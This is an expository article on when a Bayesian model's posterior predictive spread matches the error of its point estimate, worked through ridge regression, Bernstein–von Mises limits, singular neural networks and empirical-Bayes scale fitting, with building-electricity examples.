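# When a Bayesian model's predictive spread matches the error of its point estimate, and how to read uncertainty from trained networks

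## Point estimates, posteriors and the two quantities to compare

A Bayesian model treats its unknown parameters as random and uses data to update a probability distribution over them, so its output for a new case is also a distribution. The centre of that distribution serves as the prediction, and people commonly read its width as an estimate of how wrong the prediction is likely to be. Researchers have applied this approach to neural networks in the hope that the width will help users identify which outputs to distrust. This depends on the spread of the posterior distribution matching the error of the fitted model. The two are defined quite differently, and in models with more parameters than training examples they can differ by large factors.

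Consider a model that predicts a building's electricity use for tomorrow from the weather forecast and past meter readings. It predicts 40 kilowatt-hours, and its distribution for the expected use has a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is 4. Suppose the true expected use, over all days with the same weather and readings, is 45. The squared error is then 25, about six times the variance. One error of this size is weak evidence of a problem, since even a correct spread allows for an occasional large error, but if such errors were routine the model would be badly overconfident. Baek, Berchuck and Mukherjee (2023), in *Asymptotics of Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation in Random Features Regression*, call the expected error the "frequentist's true risk" and the variance of the model's predictive distribution the "Bayesian's risk". Anyone with the model can compute the variance, but calculating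 the error, which is what the user wants to know, requires assumptions about the unknown process behind the data.

### From prior to prediction

Write $f(x)$ for the true function, the expected label at input $x$. Each label $y$ equals $f(x)$ plus random noise. The model offers a family of candidate functions $f_w(x)$, one for each setting $w$ of its parameters. The *prior* $p(w)$ is a distribution over those settings that the modeller chooses before seeing data. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability of the labels in the dataset $D$ under a given setting, and it includes an assumed noise variance $\sigma^2$. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*:

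$$p(w \mid D) \propto p(D \mid w)\,p(w).$$

There are two common ways to get a single prediction from the posterior. The *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori) is the parameter setting with the highest posterior density, and its prediction is the function that setting produces. The *Bayesian model average* averages the predictions of all settings, weighted by the posterior, to give $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[f_w(x) \mid D]$. The *posterior spread* is the posterior variance of the function value, $s^2(x) = \mathrm{Var}(f_w(x) \mid D)$. Adding the assumed noise gives the *predictive variance* for a new label, $\sigma^2 + s^2(x)$. The *error* of a point prediction is its mean squared difference from $f(x)$, excluding label noise.

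The sum $\sigma^2 + s^2(x)$ is a case of the law of total variance, which *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) uses to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The noise term is *aleatoric*, meaning it would remain even if someone knew the parameters exactly. The spread is *epistemic*, because it comes from lack of knowledge, and in principle it shrinks with more data. The division depends on the model. In the paper's example, a die roll is random only for a model that ignores the microscopic details of the throw. Similarly, a forecasting model without the building's events calendar has to treat the extra use on conference days as noise, but a model with the calendar could learn it.

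The spread $s^2(x)$ also does not cover a wrong choice of model class, which Haußmann and colleagues count as epistemic uncertainty. It measures disagreement only among functions the model can represent, so if all of them are wrong in the same way, the spread can be small and the error large.

### When the MAP estimate, the posterior mean and ridge regression coincide

The cleanest case is a model that is linear in its weights, $f_w(x) = \phi(x)^\top w$, where $\phi(x)$ is a fixed list of features. Give each weight an independent Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$, and assume Gaussian noise. Stack the features of the $n$ training examples as the rows of a matrix $\Phi$. Up to a constant, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

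$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert y - \Phi w\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\tau^2}\lVert w\rVert^2 .$$

Multiplying by $2\sigma^2/n$ leaves the minimum where it was and gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\lVert y - \Phi w\rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\tau^2}.$$

This is the objective of ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights, so the MAP estimate is the ridge estimate. The expression is quadratic in $w$, so the posterior is Gaussian and has its peak at its mean. Because the prediction is linear in $w$, predicting with the average weights gives the same answer as averaging the predictions.

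Popa, Basu and Wells (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification of Next Generation Reservoir Computing*, use this scaling for a forecasting method that trains only linear weights on fixed nonlinear features of past readings. In their setting, as in any ridge regression, the estimate and the spread are

$$\hat w = (\Phi^\top\Phi + n\lambda I)^{-1}\Phi^\top y, \qquad s^2(x) = \sigma^2\,\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi + n\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x).$$

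Unless the modeller estimates $\sigma^2$ from the labels $y$, the labels affect the point estimate but not the spread. The spread then depends on the training data only through the inputs, so it would be the same for an easy target and a hard one. With $\lambda$ held fixed, changing the noise variance $\sigma^2$ rescales the spread but leaves the estimate unchanged, as *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) notes for the posterior mean. Two models can therefore make identical predictions with spreads that differ tenfold, so good predictions are not evidence that the spread has the right size.

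Even in linear models, the MAP estimate and the posterior mean can differ if the prior is not Gaussian. With a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero, the MAP estimate becomes the lasso, which sets many weights exactly to zero, while the posterior mean does not.

In a deep network, minimising a training loss is still equivalent to finding a MAP solution, as *On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (2023) notes, with the weight penalty acting as the prior. But the function is no longer linear in the weights, and the posterior is no longer Gaussian. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so the number of identical peaks grows factorially with the number of neurons, as Rochussen (2024) notes in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian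 Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) trains a network with two hidden neurons 10,000 times and shows that the main peak of the posterior appears twice, in mirror image. Averaging those two peaks gives both neurons the same weights, which usually produces a different and worse function. The posterior mean of the weights is therefore useless here, but the average of the predictions still makes sense because duplicates of one function all predict the same thing.

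Besides duplicates, another difficulty is that the predictive distribution at a single input can have several separate peaks. Fisher and Marzouk (2025) found this for some network sizes in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* They restricted the first layer of a two-layer network to 200,000 random candidates, which let them calculate the predictive distribution exactly as a mixture of Gaussians. When there are several peaks, one parameter setting represents only one of them, and a spread measured around it leaves out the distance to the others.

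### Why the spread looks like an error estimate

There is a good reason to expect the spread to equal the error, and it holds for every model above, deep networks included. Suppose that nature draws the true function from the model's own prior and then generates the labels with the model's own noise. This is a *matched prior*. The truth and the data now have a joint distribution, and by Bayes' rule the distribution of the truth given the data is exactly the posterior. The model average $m(x)$ is the mean of that distribution, so the expected squared distance from it is the variance:

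$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m(x))^2 \mid D\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(f(x)\mid D\big) = s^2(x).$$

Averaging both sides over datasets gives the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-m(x))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[s^2(x)\big].$$

The argument holds for any number of parameters and any sample size. By the same reasoning, any other prediction $g(x)$ calculated from the data has an expected error of $s^2(x) + (g(x)-m(x))^2$. The model average $m(x)$ is therefore the best possible prediction in squared error, which is why *Building Conformal Prediction Intervals with Approximate Message Passing* (2024) calls the matched case "Bayes-optimal". Even with a perfect prior, a deep network's MAP prediction has a larger expected error than the spread whenever it differs from the average.

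An example with one weight illustrates the identity. An analyst has four daily readings from a building and wants to estimate how far its average daily use is from the norm for similar buildings. In suitable units, the noise variance and the prior variance of the deviation across buildings are both 1. The posterior mean is the sum of the four readings divided by 5, and the posterior spread is $1/5 = 0.20$. If the building's true deviation is $w_0$, the estimate is too close to zero by $w_0/5$ on average and has variance $4/25$ across sets of readings. Its error is therefore $0.16 + 0.04\,w_0^2$.

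| True deviation | Error | Posterior spread | Error ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 2.6 |
| Average over buildings, true variance 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Average over buildings, true variance 4 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1.6 |

The 0.16 measures how much the estimate varies from dataset to dataset, and the 0.20 measures the uncertainty about the weights given a single dataset. *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* (2026) distinguishes these two quantities for ridge regression in general. The second is larger, and the excess represents the squared bias that the prior causes by pulling the estimate towards zero. Popa and colleagues derive this decomposition for any number of features. If the true weights come from the matched prior, the average squared bias equals the excess exactly, but for one particular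 set of weights the squared bias can be anything from zero upwards.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) restates a result of Dobriban and Wager that is another instance of the identity. When the noise variance is 1 and the weights are drawn from the matched prior, ridge regression predicts labels with expected squared error $1 + d_{\text{eff}}/n$, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. The effective dimension adds up, over directions in weight space, how far the data rather than the prior determine each one. In the building example it is 0.8, and $0.8/4$ is again 0.20.

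The identity averages over a population of buildings, but most users, like the analyst here, have only one. If that building's deviation is 3, the error averaged over repeated sets of four fresh readings is still 2.6 times the spread. Intervals are affected in the same way. A *credible set* holds a stated share of the posterior, say 95%, and its *coverage* is how often it contains the truth over repeated datasets. For one coefficient that a prior shrinks by a factor $s$, *To select or not to select* (2026) finds that the estimate's error, in units of the posterior standard deviation, is approximately normal with mean $-\delta$ and variance $s$, where $\delta$ grows with the size of the true coefficient. For the coverage to agree with the stated share, the mean would need to be 0 and the variance 1. In the building example $s$ is 0.8, so the 95% credible interval covers a true deviation of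 0 about 97% of the time and a true deviation of 3 only about 75% of the time.

The prior can also be wrong for the whole population, as in the last row of the table, where the buildings vary more than the analyst assumed. A neural network's prior is normally wrong in this way. It is typically a Gaussian on each weight, which people choose for convenience, without evidence that it fits electricity use or any other quantity.

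The identity holds at each input separately, but only as an average over possible true values. Suppose the analyst estimates separate deviations for workdays and holidays, with four readings of each, and the true values are 0 for workdays and $\sqrt{2}$ for holidays. The errors are 0.16 and 0.24, and the spread is 0.20 for both. The average error over the two kinds of day equals the spread, but the error on each kind differs from it by a fifth of the spread.

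### The classical guarantee and its limits

Statisticians have a standard answer to the worry about a single fixed truth, which is to collect more data. With $n$ readings the ratio of error to spread in the building example is $(n + w_0^2)/(n+1)$. For a deviation of 3 it falls from 2.6 at four readings to 1.08 at a hundred. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this. Castillo and Nickl (2013), in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, trace it from Laplace through von Mises to Le Cam. In the form that Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, gives for a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, it reads

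$$\mathrm{TV}\Big(\sqrt{n}\,(\theta-\hat\theta_n)\,\big|\,D,\;\; \mathcal{N}\big(0,\,I(\theta^*)^{-1}\big)\Big) \to 0 \quad\text{in probability as } n\to\infty .$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\hat\theta_n$ is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the setting that fits the data best without a prior. The Fisher information $I(\theta^*)$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from the truth. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The formula means that the posterior approaches a Gaussian centered on the best fit, with a covariance that shrinks like $1/n$ and does not depend on the prior. The maximum-likelihood estimate scatters around the truth with the same covariance. As Katsevich (2024) explains in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*,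 credible sets therefore become confidence sets of the same level, so a 95% set contains the fixed truth in about 95% of repeated datasets.

The prior has a negligible effect on the posterior because it is nearly constant over the small region where the likelihood concentrates. *Bernstein von Mises Theorems for Gaussian Regression with increasing number of regressors* (2010) points out that this condition becomes harder to satisfy as the number of parameters grows, since the region must be large enough to hold the posterior and small enough for the prior to be flat across it. Katsevich proves that, up to a factor that depends on the model, a sample much larger than the square of the number of parameters is enough for a broad class of regression models. With a million parameters, that condition would require well over a trillion examples. Linear regression with Gaussian noise needs fewer,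 but the sample must still be much larger than the number of parameters.

An overparameterised model has the opposite proportions, and in the linear case the consequence is easy to see. With $p$ weights and $n < p$ examples, there are at least $p-n$ directions in weight space that no training input touches. In those directions the posterior variance is $\tau^2$, exactly what it was before training. The prior has not washed out, and part of the spread is simply the modeller's original assumption. (In infinite-dimensional models the theorem can fail outright, as Cox and Freedman showed.)

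More data would not make a neural network fully satisfy the theorem's conditions either. The theorem requires an invertible Fisher information matrix, which means that every small change in the parameters must change the model's output. Models that break this condition are called *singular*, and *The Loss Kernel* (2025) classifies neural networks of virtually any architecture as singular. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) gives a four-parameter example, $\gamma + \delta\,\sigma(\alpha+\beta x)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $\delta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, the output is $1/2$ whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are, so no amount of data can determine them. The choice of point prediction also matters more in singular models. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues,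 2020), the MAP estimate and the Bayesian average have the same expected error to leading order in regular (non-singular) models, but the MAP estimate is generally worse in singular ones.

The predictive spread also does not have to shrink when a network grows along with its data. Fisher and Marzouk put a prior on first-layer settings that all fit the training data equally well, and found that the predictive distribution did not contract as they increased the sample size, input dimension and width in proportion. Making only the last layer Bayesian does not restore the classical setting, because the network has learned that layer's input features from the same data. *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) describes this departure from the classical setting.

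### What to settle before comparing them

Using a spread as an error signal requires first deciding what counts as error. Measured against the true function, the building with a deviation of 3 has an error of 0.52 and a spread of 0.20, a ratio of 2.6. If error is measured against new meter readings instead, the noise variance of 1 is added to both sides, giving 1.52 and 1.20. The ratio falls to about 1.3, so noise makes the mismatch look smaller. A tester can observe new labels but not the true function, which is why Haußmann and colleagues concentrate on predictive uncertainty. Either comparison is legitimate if both sides include the noise or both leave it out. Comparing an error without noise, 0.52, to a spread with noise, 1.20, would make an overconfident model look cautious. Baek and colleagues' predictive variance includes label noise but their risk does not, so they subtract the noise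 before comparing the limits.

How closely the spread must match the error depends on the decision being made. A utility that holds reserve capacity for a thousand buildings together may need only the average spread to match the average error. An operator who acts on one building's forecast needs a match at that input, which is a much stronger requirement. Someone who sends the least certain tenth of forecasts to a human for review needs only the right order, since multiplying every spread by ten would select the same cases. A model can get the size right on average and the order wrong, or the reverse. In the workday and holiday example, the average spread is exactly right, but the ranking is useless because both kinds of day have the same spread. A model whose spread was a tenth of its error at every input would rank its forecasts perfectly but be overconfident in all of them.

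## Ridge regression: calculating when spread equals error

For the single weight in the building example, the error ranged from 0.8 to 2.6 times the spread, depending on the building. This ratio is more predictable in ridge regression with thousands of weights. If the inputs are random and no feature stands out, the ratio doesn't depend on the individual weights. It depends only on the number of weights per example, the true strengths of signal and noise, and the strengths the model assumes.

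### Bias, estimation variance and spread

Suppose the labels follow $y = \phi(x)^\top w_0 + \varepsilon$, with $n$ examples, $p$ weights and $\gamma = p/n$. The true noise variance is $\sigma^2$ and the true signal strength is $s^2 = \lVert w_0\rVert^2$. (This $s^2$ is a different quantity from the spread $s^2(x)$.) If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, $s^2$ is the variance of the true function across inputs, so $s^2/\sigma^2$ is the signal-to-noise ratio.

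The model has its own version of both numbers. It assumes a noise variance $\sigma_a^2$, and its prior variance $\tau^2$ on each weight adds up to an assumed signal $s_a^2 = p\tau^2$. The ridge penalty is then

$$\lambda = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{n\tau^2} = \gamma\,\frac{\sigma_a^2}{s_a^2}.$$

The penalty therefore fixes only the assumed noise-to-signal ratio, $r = \sigma_a^2/s_a^2 = \lambda/\gamma$, but the spread also depends on the absolute size of $\sigma_a^2$.

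Popa and colleagues take the case where the assumed noise is right, $\sigma_a^2 = \sigma^2$. Write $S = \Phi^\top\Phi/n$ for the sample covariance of the features and $A = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Substituting the true labels into the ridge formula gives

$$\hat w - w_0 = -\lambda A w_0 + \tfrac{1}{n}A\Phi^\top\varepsilon .$$

The first term is the pull towards zero, and it would be there even if the labels had no noise. The second is the effect of the noise. Squaring and averaging over the noise, and over new inputs whose features have covariance $\Sigma$, splits the error into a squared bias $B$ and an estimation variance $V$:

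$$B = \lambda^2 w_0^\top A\Sigma A w_0, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A S A).$$

The posterior spread, averaged over the same inputs, is $P = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma A)$. Since $AS = I - \lambda A$, the matrix $ASA$ equals $A - \lambda A^2$, and subtracting gives

$$P - (B+V) = \lambda\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}M - \lambda\,w_0^\top M w_0\right), \qquad M = A\Sigma A .$$

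This identity holds exactly for any sample size and any training inputs. The spread always exceeds the estimation variance, as it did in the building example, so whether the spread is larger or smaller than the error depends on the size of the bias.

It helps to look at one direction in weight space at a time. Take $\Sigma = I$ and an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $x$, which measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. Let $c$ be the component of $w_0$ along it. The spread there is $\sigma^2/(n(x+\lambda))$, the estimation variance is $\sigma^2x/(n(x+\lambda)^2)$ and the squared bias is $\lambda^2c^2/(x+\lambda)^2$. Spread minus error is therefore

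$$\frac{\lambda}{(x+\lambda)^2}\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n} - \lambda c^2\right),$$

which is zero exactly when $c^2 = \sigma^2/(n\lambda) = \tau^2$. The spread is right in a direction if the squared true weight equals the variance that the prior gave it. In a direction that no training input touches, $x = 0$, the estimate stays at zero, the error is $c^2$ and the spread is $\tau^2$. There the comparison is simply between the truth and the prior.

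### The condition for equality

To get numbers, let $n$ and $p$ grow together with $\gamma$ fixed, and let the inputs be Gaussian and isotropic ($\Sigma = I$). The eigenvalues of $S$ then settle into a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. For $\gamma = 2$, half of them are zero and the rest lie between 0.17 and 5.83, although every eigenvalue of the true covariance is 1. Let $I_1$ and $I_2$ be the averages of $1/(x+\lambda)$ and $1/(x+\lambda)^2$ over this law. The first has a closed form,

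$$I_1 = \frac{\gamma-1-\lambda+\sqrt{(1-\gamma+\lambda)^2+4\gamma\lambda}}{2\gamma\lambda},$$

and $I_2$ is minus its derivative in $\lambda$. In the limit, Popa and colleagues' quantities become

$$\text{error} = \sigma^2\gamma(I_1-\lambda I_2) + s^2\lambda^2 I_2, \qquad \text{spread} = \sigma^2\gamma I_1,$$

$$\text{spread} - \text{error} = \lambda I_2\,(\sigma^2\gamma - s^2\lambda).$$

The two agree when $s^2\lambda = \sigma^2\gamma$, or equivalently when $r = \sigma^2/s^2$, so that the assumed noise-to-signal ratio is the true one. (A signal-to-noise threshold also appears in the random-features networks that Baek and colleagues analyse.)

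The matching identity in the previous section required averaging over many possible truths, but here one fixed $w_0$ is enough. The eigenvectors of $S$ point in random directions relative to $w_0$, so the squared components of $w_0$ along them average out and only its length matters.

The same penalty also minimises the error. Popa and colleagues show that the derivative of the limiting error is $2(s^2\lambda - \sigma^2\gamma)$ times a positive integral, so the only minimum is at $\lambda_* = \sigma^2\gamma/s^2$. This is consistent with the model average being optimal under a matched prior, because ridge regression at $\lambda_*$ is the posterior mean under a prior of the right size, as *Ridge Regression* (2019) notes. *Ridge regression and asymptotic minimax estimation over spheres of growing dimension* (2016) had already found that the error of the best-tuned ridge estimator approaches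 $\gamma I_1$ when the noise variance is 1. The posterior spread has the same formula.

### Which scale is right decides the direction of the mismatch

The condition above came from a model that knows the noise, so a wrong penalty means a wrong prior variance. A modeller could instead know the size of the signal, perhaps from earlier studies of similar targets, and be wrong about the noise. Then $s_a^2 = s^2$, the penalty implies an assumed noise of $\lambda s^2/\gamma$, and the spread is $s^2\lambda I_1$. The point predictions and the error are unchanged, and subtracting gives

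$$\text{spread} - \text{error} = (s^2\lambda - \sigma^2\gamma)(I_1 - \lambda I_2).$$

The last factor is the average of $x/(x+\lambda)^2$, which is positive, so the difference between spread and error has the opposite sign from the previous case. When the penalty is too small, the spread is too large if the model has the correct noise level, and too small if it has the correct signal strength.

The table below uses two weights per example ($\gamma = 2$), $s^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.25$. The coverage columns are for nominal 95% intervals for a new label.

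| λ | Error | Spread, noise known | Coverage | Spread, signal known | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.678 | 2.204 | 99.9% | 0.551 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 95% | 0.640 | 95% |
| 2 | 0.701 | 0.195 | 82% | 0.781 | 99% |

Most of the spread in the first spread column comes from directions that the data give no information about. With $\gamma = 2$, these are half of all directions, and they contribute 0.5 to the error in every row. When the noise is known and $\lambda = 0.125$, the prior implies a signal of 4, but the true signal is 1, so these directions contribute 2.0 to the spread. At $\lambda = 2$, the implied signal is 0.25 and they contribute only 0.125. If the signal is known instead, they contribute the correct 0.5 in every row, and the remaining mismatch between spread and error is much smaller.

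A single formula covers both cases and everything between them:

$$\frac{\text{error}}{\text{spread}} = (1-\omega)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_a^2} + \omega\,\frac{s^2}{s_a^2}, \qquad \omega = \frac{\lambda I_2}{I_1}.$$

The ratio is a weighted average of how far the model understates the noise and how far it understates the signal. This is the isotropic case of a result in Sollich's *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models*. A Gaussian process is a prior placed directly on functions, and Bayesian linear regression is one example. In the three rows of the table, $\omega$ lies between 0.86 and 0.92, so the assumed signal matters far more than the assumed noise. With ten examples per weight, the same signal and noise, and the best penalty, $\omega$ is only 0.03, so getting the noise right matters far more in that classical setting. This may be why people give the prior's scale too little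 attention in overparameterised models.

In the table, the error stays within 10% of its minimum over a sixteenfold range of penalties, while the spread with known noise changes by a factor of eleven. A modeller who chooses $\lambda$ by comparing validation errors may therefore easily end up some way from $\lambda_*$. The predictions would be almost as accurate, but the spread could be badly wrong.

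### Coverage and a simulation

In this setting the errors on new labels are approximately Gaussian, so the ratio of variances determines coverage. If $G$ is the standard normal distribution function and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, Popa and colleagues show that the coverage tends to

$$2\,G\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 + \text{spread}}{\sigma^2 + \text{error}}}\right) - 1$$

when the noise is known. (For the last column of the table, the assumed noise replaces $\sigma^2$ in the numerator.) Label noise softens the mismatch, as it did in the building example. At $\lambda = 2$ with known noise, the interval for a new label covers 82% of the time, but an interval for the function value itself, without the noise, would cover only about 70%.

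Popa and colleagues tested these formulas in their second experiment. They fitted ridge regression to 400 examples with Gaussian features and Gaussian noise of variance 1. They varied $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25, the penalty over 0.05, 0.2 and 1, and the signal-to-noise ratio over 0.25, 1 and 4, which gives 54 settings. Each setting had 1,500 test points and 100 repetitions. The Bayesian intervals used the true noise variance. The researchers also built conformal intervals, whose width comes from errors on 400 further held-out examples. The formula puts the boundary between Bayesian intervals that are too wide and those that are too narrow at $s^2/\sigma^2 = \gamma/\lambda$, so the intervals should be too wide in 40 settings, too narrow in 12 and on the boundary in 2.

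The simulated widths followed the finite-sample identity closely, including the changes of sign, and coverage followed its theoretical limit. The settings where the Bayesian interval was the narrower of the two were on the undercoverage side of the boundary. The interval was narrow there because the model was overconfident, not because it had extracted more information from the data.

By the formula, the lowest coverage on the grid is about 84%, at $\lambda = 1$, a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 and $\gamma = 0.25$. The cause is the heavy penalty, which is equivalent to assuming a signal of 0.25 when the true value is 4. A shortage of data isn't to blame, since the model has four examples for every weight. The error is 1.25, more than nine times the spread of 0.13, but coverage falls only to 84% because the noise variance of 1 is added to both, which brings their ratio much closer to 1. The experiment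 is good evidence that the limits are accurate at a few hundred examples. It doesn't test whether real features behave like isotropic Gaussian ones, because the simulation assumes they do.

Real features are usually correlated, and then $s^2$, $\sigma^2$, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are not enough to determine whether the spread equals the error. The bias term $\lambda^2w_0^\top A\Sigma A w_0$ also depends on how the true weights line up with the directions in which the inputs vary. If they lie mostly along strongly varying directions, the data determine them well, so the bias is small and the spread exceeds the error, even when the prior has the right total size. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, show that the best penalty is again $\gamma\sigma^2/s^2$ for any feature covariance if the true weights are random, with mean zero and equal variances. This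 assumes that the true weights have no preferred alignment with the features, which is hard to check with a single real dataset.

Coverage can also depend on the prior when the prior is not Gaussian. Lee, Deb and Mukherjee (2025), in *CLT in high-dimensional Bayesian linear regression with low SNR*, allow any prior with bounded support and study data too weak to overwhelm it. They derive a limiting coverage for credible intervals on averages over many weights, and it equals the stated level when the prior is correct. For random inputs with independent entries, some of their results need $p$ to be much smaller than $n^{2/3}$. A prior can therefore still matter in a model with far fewer weights than examples, if the signal is weak enough.

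### What the labels contribute

When the prior and the noise variance are fixed, the spread does not depend on the labels. Suppose two analysts with the prior from the building example collect four readings each. One gets 1, 1, 1, 1 and the other gets 9, −7, 9, −7. Both sets add up to 4, so both posterior means are 0.8. Both spreads are 0.20, even though the second set is almost impossible if the noise variance is 1.

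Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, discuss the same behaviour in Gaussian processes and call it "clearly undesirable". The usual remedy is *empirical Bayes*, which chooses the model's scales by maximising the *marginal likelihood*, the probability density that the model gives to the training labels after averaging over the prior. If the penalty stays fixed and only the overall scale is free, the maximum is at

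$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\,y^\top V^{-1}y, \qquad V = I + \frac{\Phi\Phi^\top}{n\lambda}.$$

The spread becomes $\hat\sigma^2\,\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi+n\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)$. The labels now affect the spread, but only through $\hat\sigma^2$, which scales it by the same factor at every input. The spread drops to 0.04 for the consistent readings, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is 0.2, and rises to 12.8 for the contradictory ones, where $\hat\sigma^2$ is 64.2.

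A more elaborate prior does not necessarily do better. In *Student-t Processes as Alternatives to Gaussian Processes*, Shah, Wilson and Ghahramani (2014) put a prior on the whole covariance function instead of a single scale. They found that, after averaging over this prior, the labels still affected the predictive covariance only through one multiplying factor, and that a prior on one scale parameter gives exactly the same model.

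In the worked example, the single fitted scale factor gives spreads of 0.719, 0.640 and 0.452 for the three penalties, against errors of 0.678, 0.640 and 0.701. This is a large improvement on the known-noise column at small $\lambda$ and a smaller one at large $\lambda$. Nominal 95% intervals for new labels would cover about 93%, 95% and 96% of the time. At $\lambda = 2$ the coverage looks fine even though the spread is a third too small, because the fit estimates the noise at 0.579 when it is really 0.25. The total variance is roughly right, but the fit attributes too much of it to noise and too little to ignorance. That is acceptable if only label intervals are needed, but not if the spread is used to decide where more data would help.

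Karvonen and colleagues prove that, for noiseless data and a common family of smoothness priors with a fitted scale, the posterior standard deviation can shrink faster than the true error by at most a factor of order $n^{-1/2}$. This holds even if the prior has the wrong degree of smoothness. With a fixed scale, the overconfidence can grow much faster. They call the fitted model at worst "slowly" overconfident, but its ratio of error to spread can still grow without limit.

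### Estimating the noise when there are as many weights as examples

Fitting the penalty as well as the scale would remove the remaining mismatch if the labels contain enough information to separate signal from noise. They do in the isotropic case, where Hu and Li (2022) prove in *Misspecification Analysis of High-Dimensional Random Effects Models* that maximising the marginal likelihood over both scales recovers the true noise variance and signal-to-noise ratio as $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. This holds even if the true weights are fixed numbers rather than draws from a Gaussian prior, and even if the noise is not Gaussian. The fitted penalty therefore approaches $\lambda_*$, where spread equals error.

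The signal and noise levels can be estimated even when there are too few examples to estimate the individual weights. *Residual variance and the signal-to-noise ratio in high-dimensional linear models* (2012) shows how to do this with two statistics, the average squared label and the squared length of $\Phi^\top y/n$. Signal and noise contribute to them in different proportions, so the two statistics give two equations that can be solved for the two levels.

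Convergence can be slow. In the worked example with 400 examples, Hu and Li's formula gives the fitted signal-to-noise ratio a standard error of about 1.7 around its true value of 4. The spread is not very sensitive to the ratio when the overall scale is fitted too. If the ratio is one standard error too low, the limiting formulas put the spread 11% below the error, and if it is one standard error too high, they put the spread 4% above.

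The obvious shortcut is to estimate the noise from the training residuals, the differences between the labels and the fitted values. This works with few weights and many examples. It fails when $p$ is comparable to $n$, for two opposing reasons. A flexible model fits part of the noise, which makes the residuals too small, while the penalty prevents it from fitting all of the signal, which makes them too large. Popa and colleagues give the expected mean squared residual as

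$$\lambda^2 w_0^\top ASA\,w_0 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\operatorname{tr}(I-H)^2,$$

where $H = \Phi A\Phi^\top/n$ is the matrix that turns labels into fitted values. The first term is the unfitted signal and the second is the remaining noise.

| λ | Mean squared training residual | True noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.070 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.300 | 0.25 |

Even at the best penalty, the mean squared residual is 0.070, which understates the noise variance of 0.25 by a factor of 3.6. A modeller who used 0.070 as the noise variance would shrink the spread from 0.640 to 0.180, and nominal 95% intervals would cover about 70% of new labels. The textbook correction divides the sum of squared residuals by $n$ minus the effective dimension rather than by $n$. It gives exactly 0.25 at $\lambda = 0.5$, but 0.095 at $\lambda = 0.125$ and 0.534 at $\lambda = 2$. The correction therefore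 depends on the match that the modeller is trying to establish.

Held-out labels avoid the overfitting, but the choice of score still matters. *Monotonicity and Double Descent in Uncertainty Estimation with Gaussian Processes* (Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2022) compares criteria for setting the scale while the penalty, and so the point prediction, stays fixed. One criterion is the average squared error of functions drawn from the posterior. This equals the error of the mean prediction plus the spread, so a spread of zero always scores best. Another is the log-likelihood of the test labels, averaged over those functions. It is highest when the assumed noise equals the point prediction's whole squared error on new labels. In the worked example at $\lambda = 0.5$ that is 0.890, which would inflate the spread to 2.28 when the error is 0.640. Neither criterion recovers the true noise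 of 0.25, but the marginal likelihood does at this penalty.

### Reading the spread input by input

The results so far concern an average over inputs. To decide which predictions to distrust, a user compares the spread at different inputs, and the absence of labels from the calculation matters most for this comparison. A factor that scales every spread equally cancels from the ratio of any two. Once the features and the penalty are fixed, the training inputs alone determine the ranking, so a modeller could compute it before collecting any labels.

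Suppose an analyst estimates separate deviations for workdays and holidays from nine workday readings and four holiday readings, with a prior variance of 1 and an assumed noise variance of 1. The spreads are 0.10 for workdays and 0.20 for holidays, so the holiday estimate appears less certain. But suppose the true noise variance is 4 on workdays, because the model omits some influence, and 0.25 on holidays, and the true deviation is 1 on both. The errors are then 0.37 for workdays and 0.08 for holidays, the opposite order. Fitting the overall scale would multiply both spreads by about 2.7, to 0.27 and 0.54, but the ranking would still be wrong.

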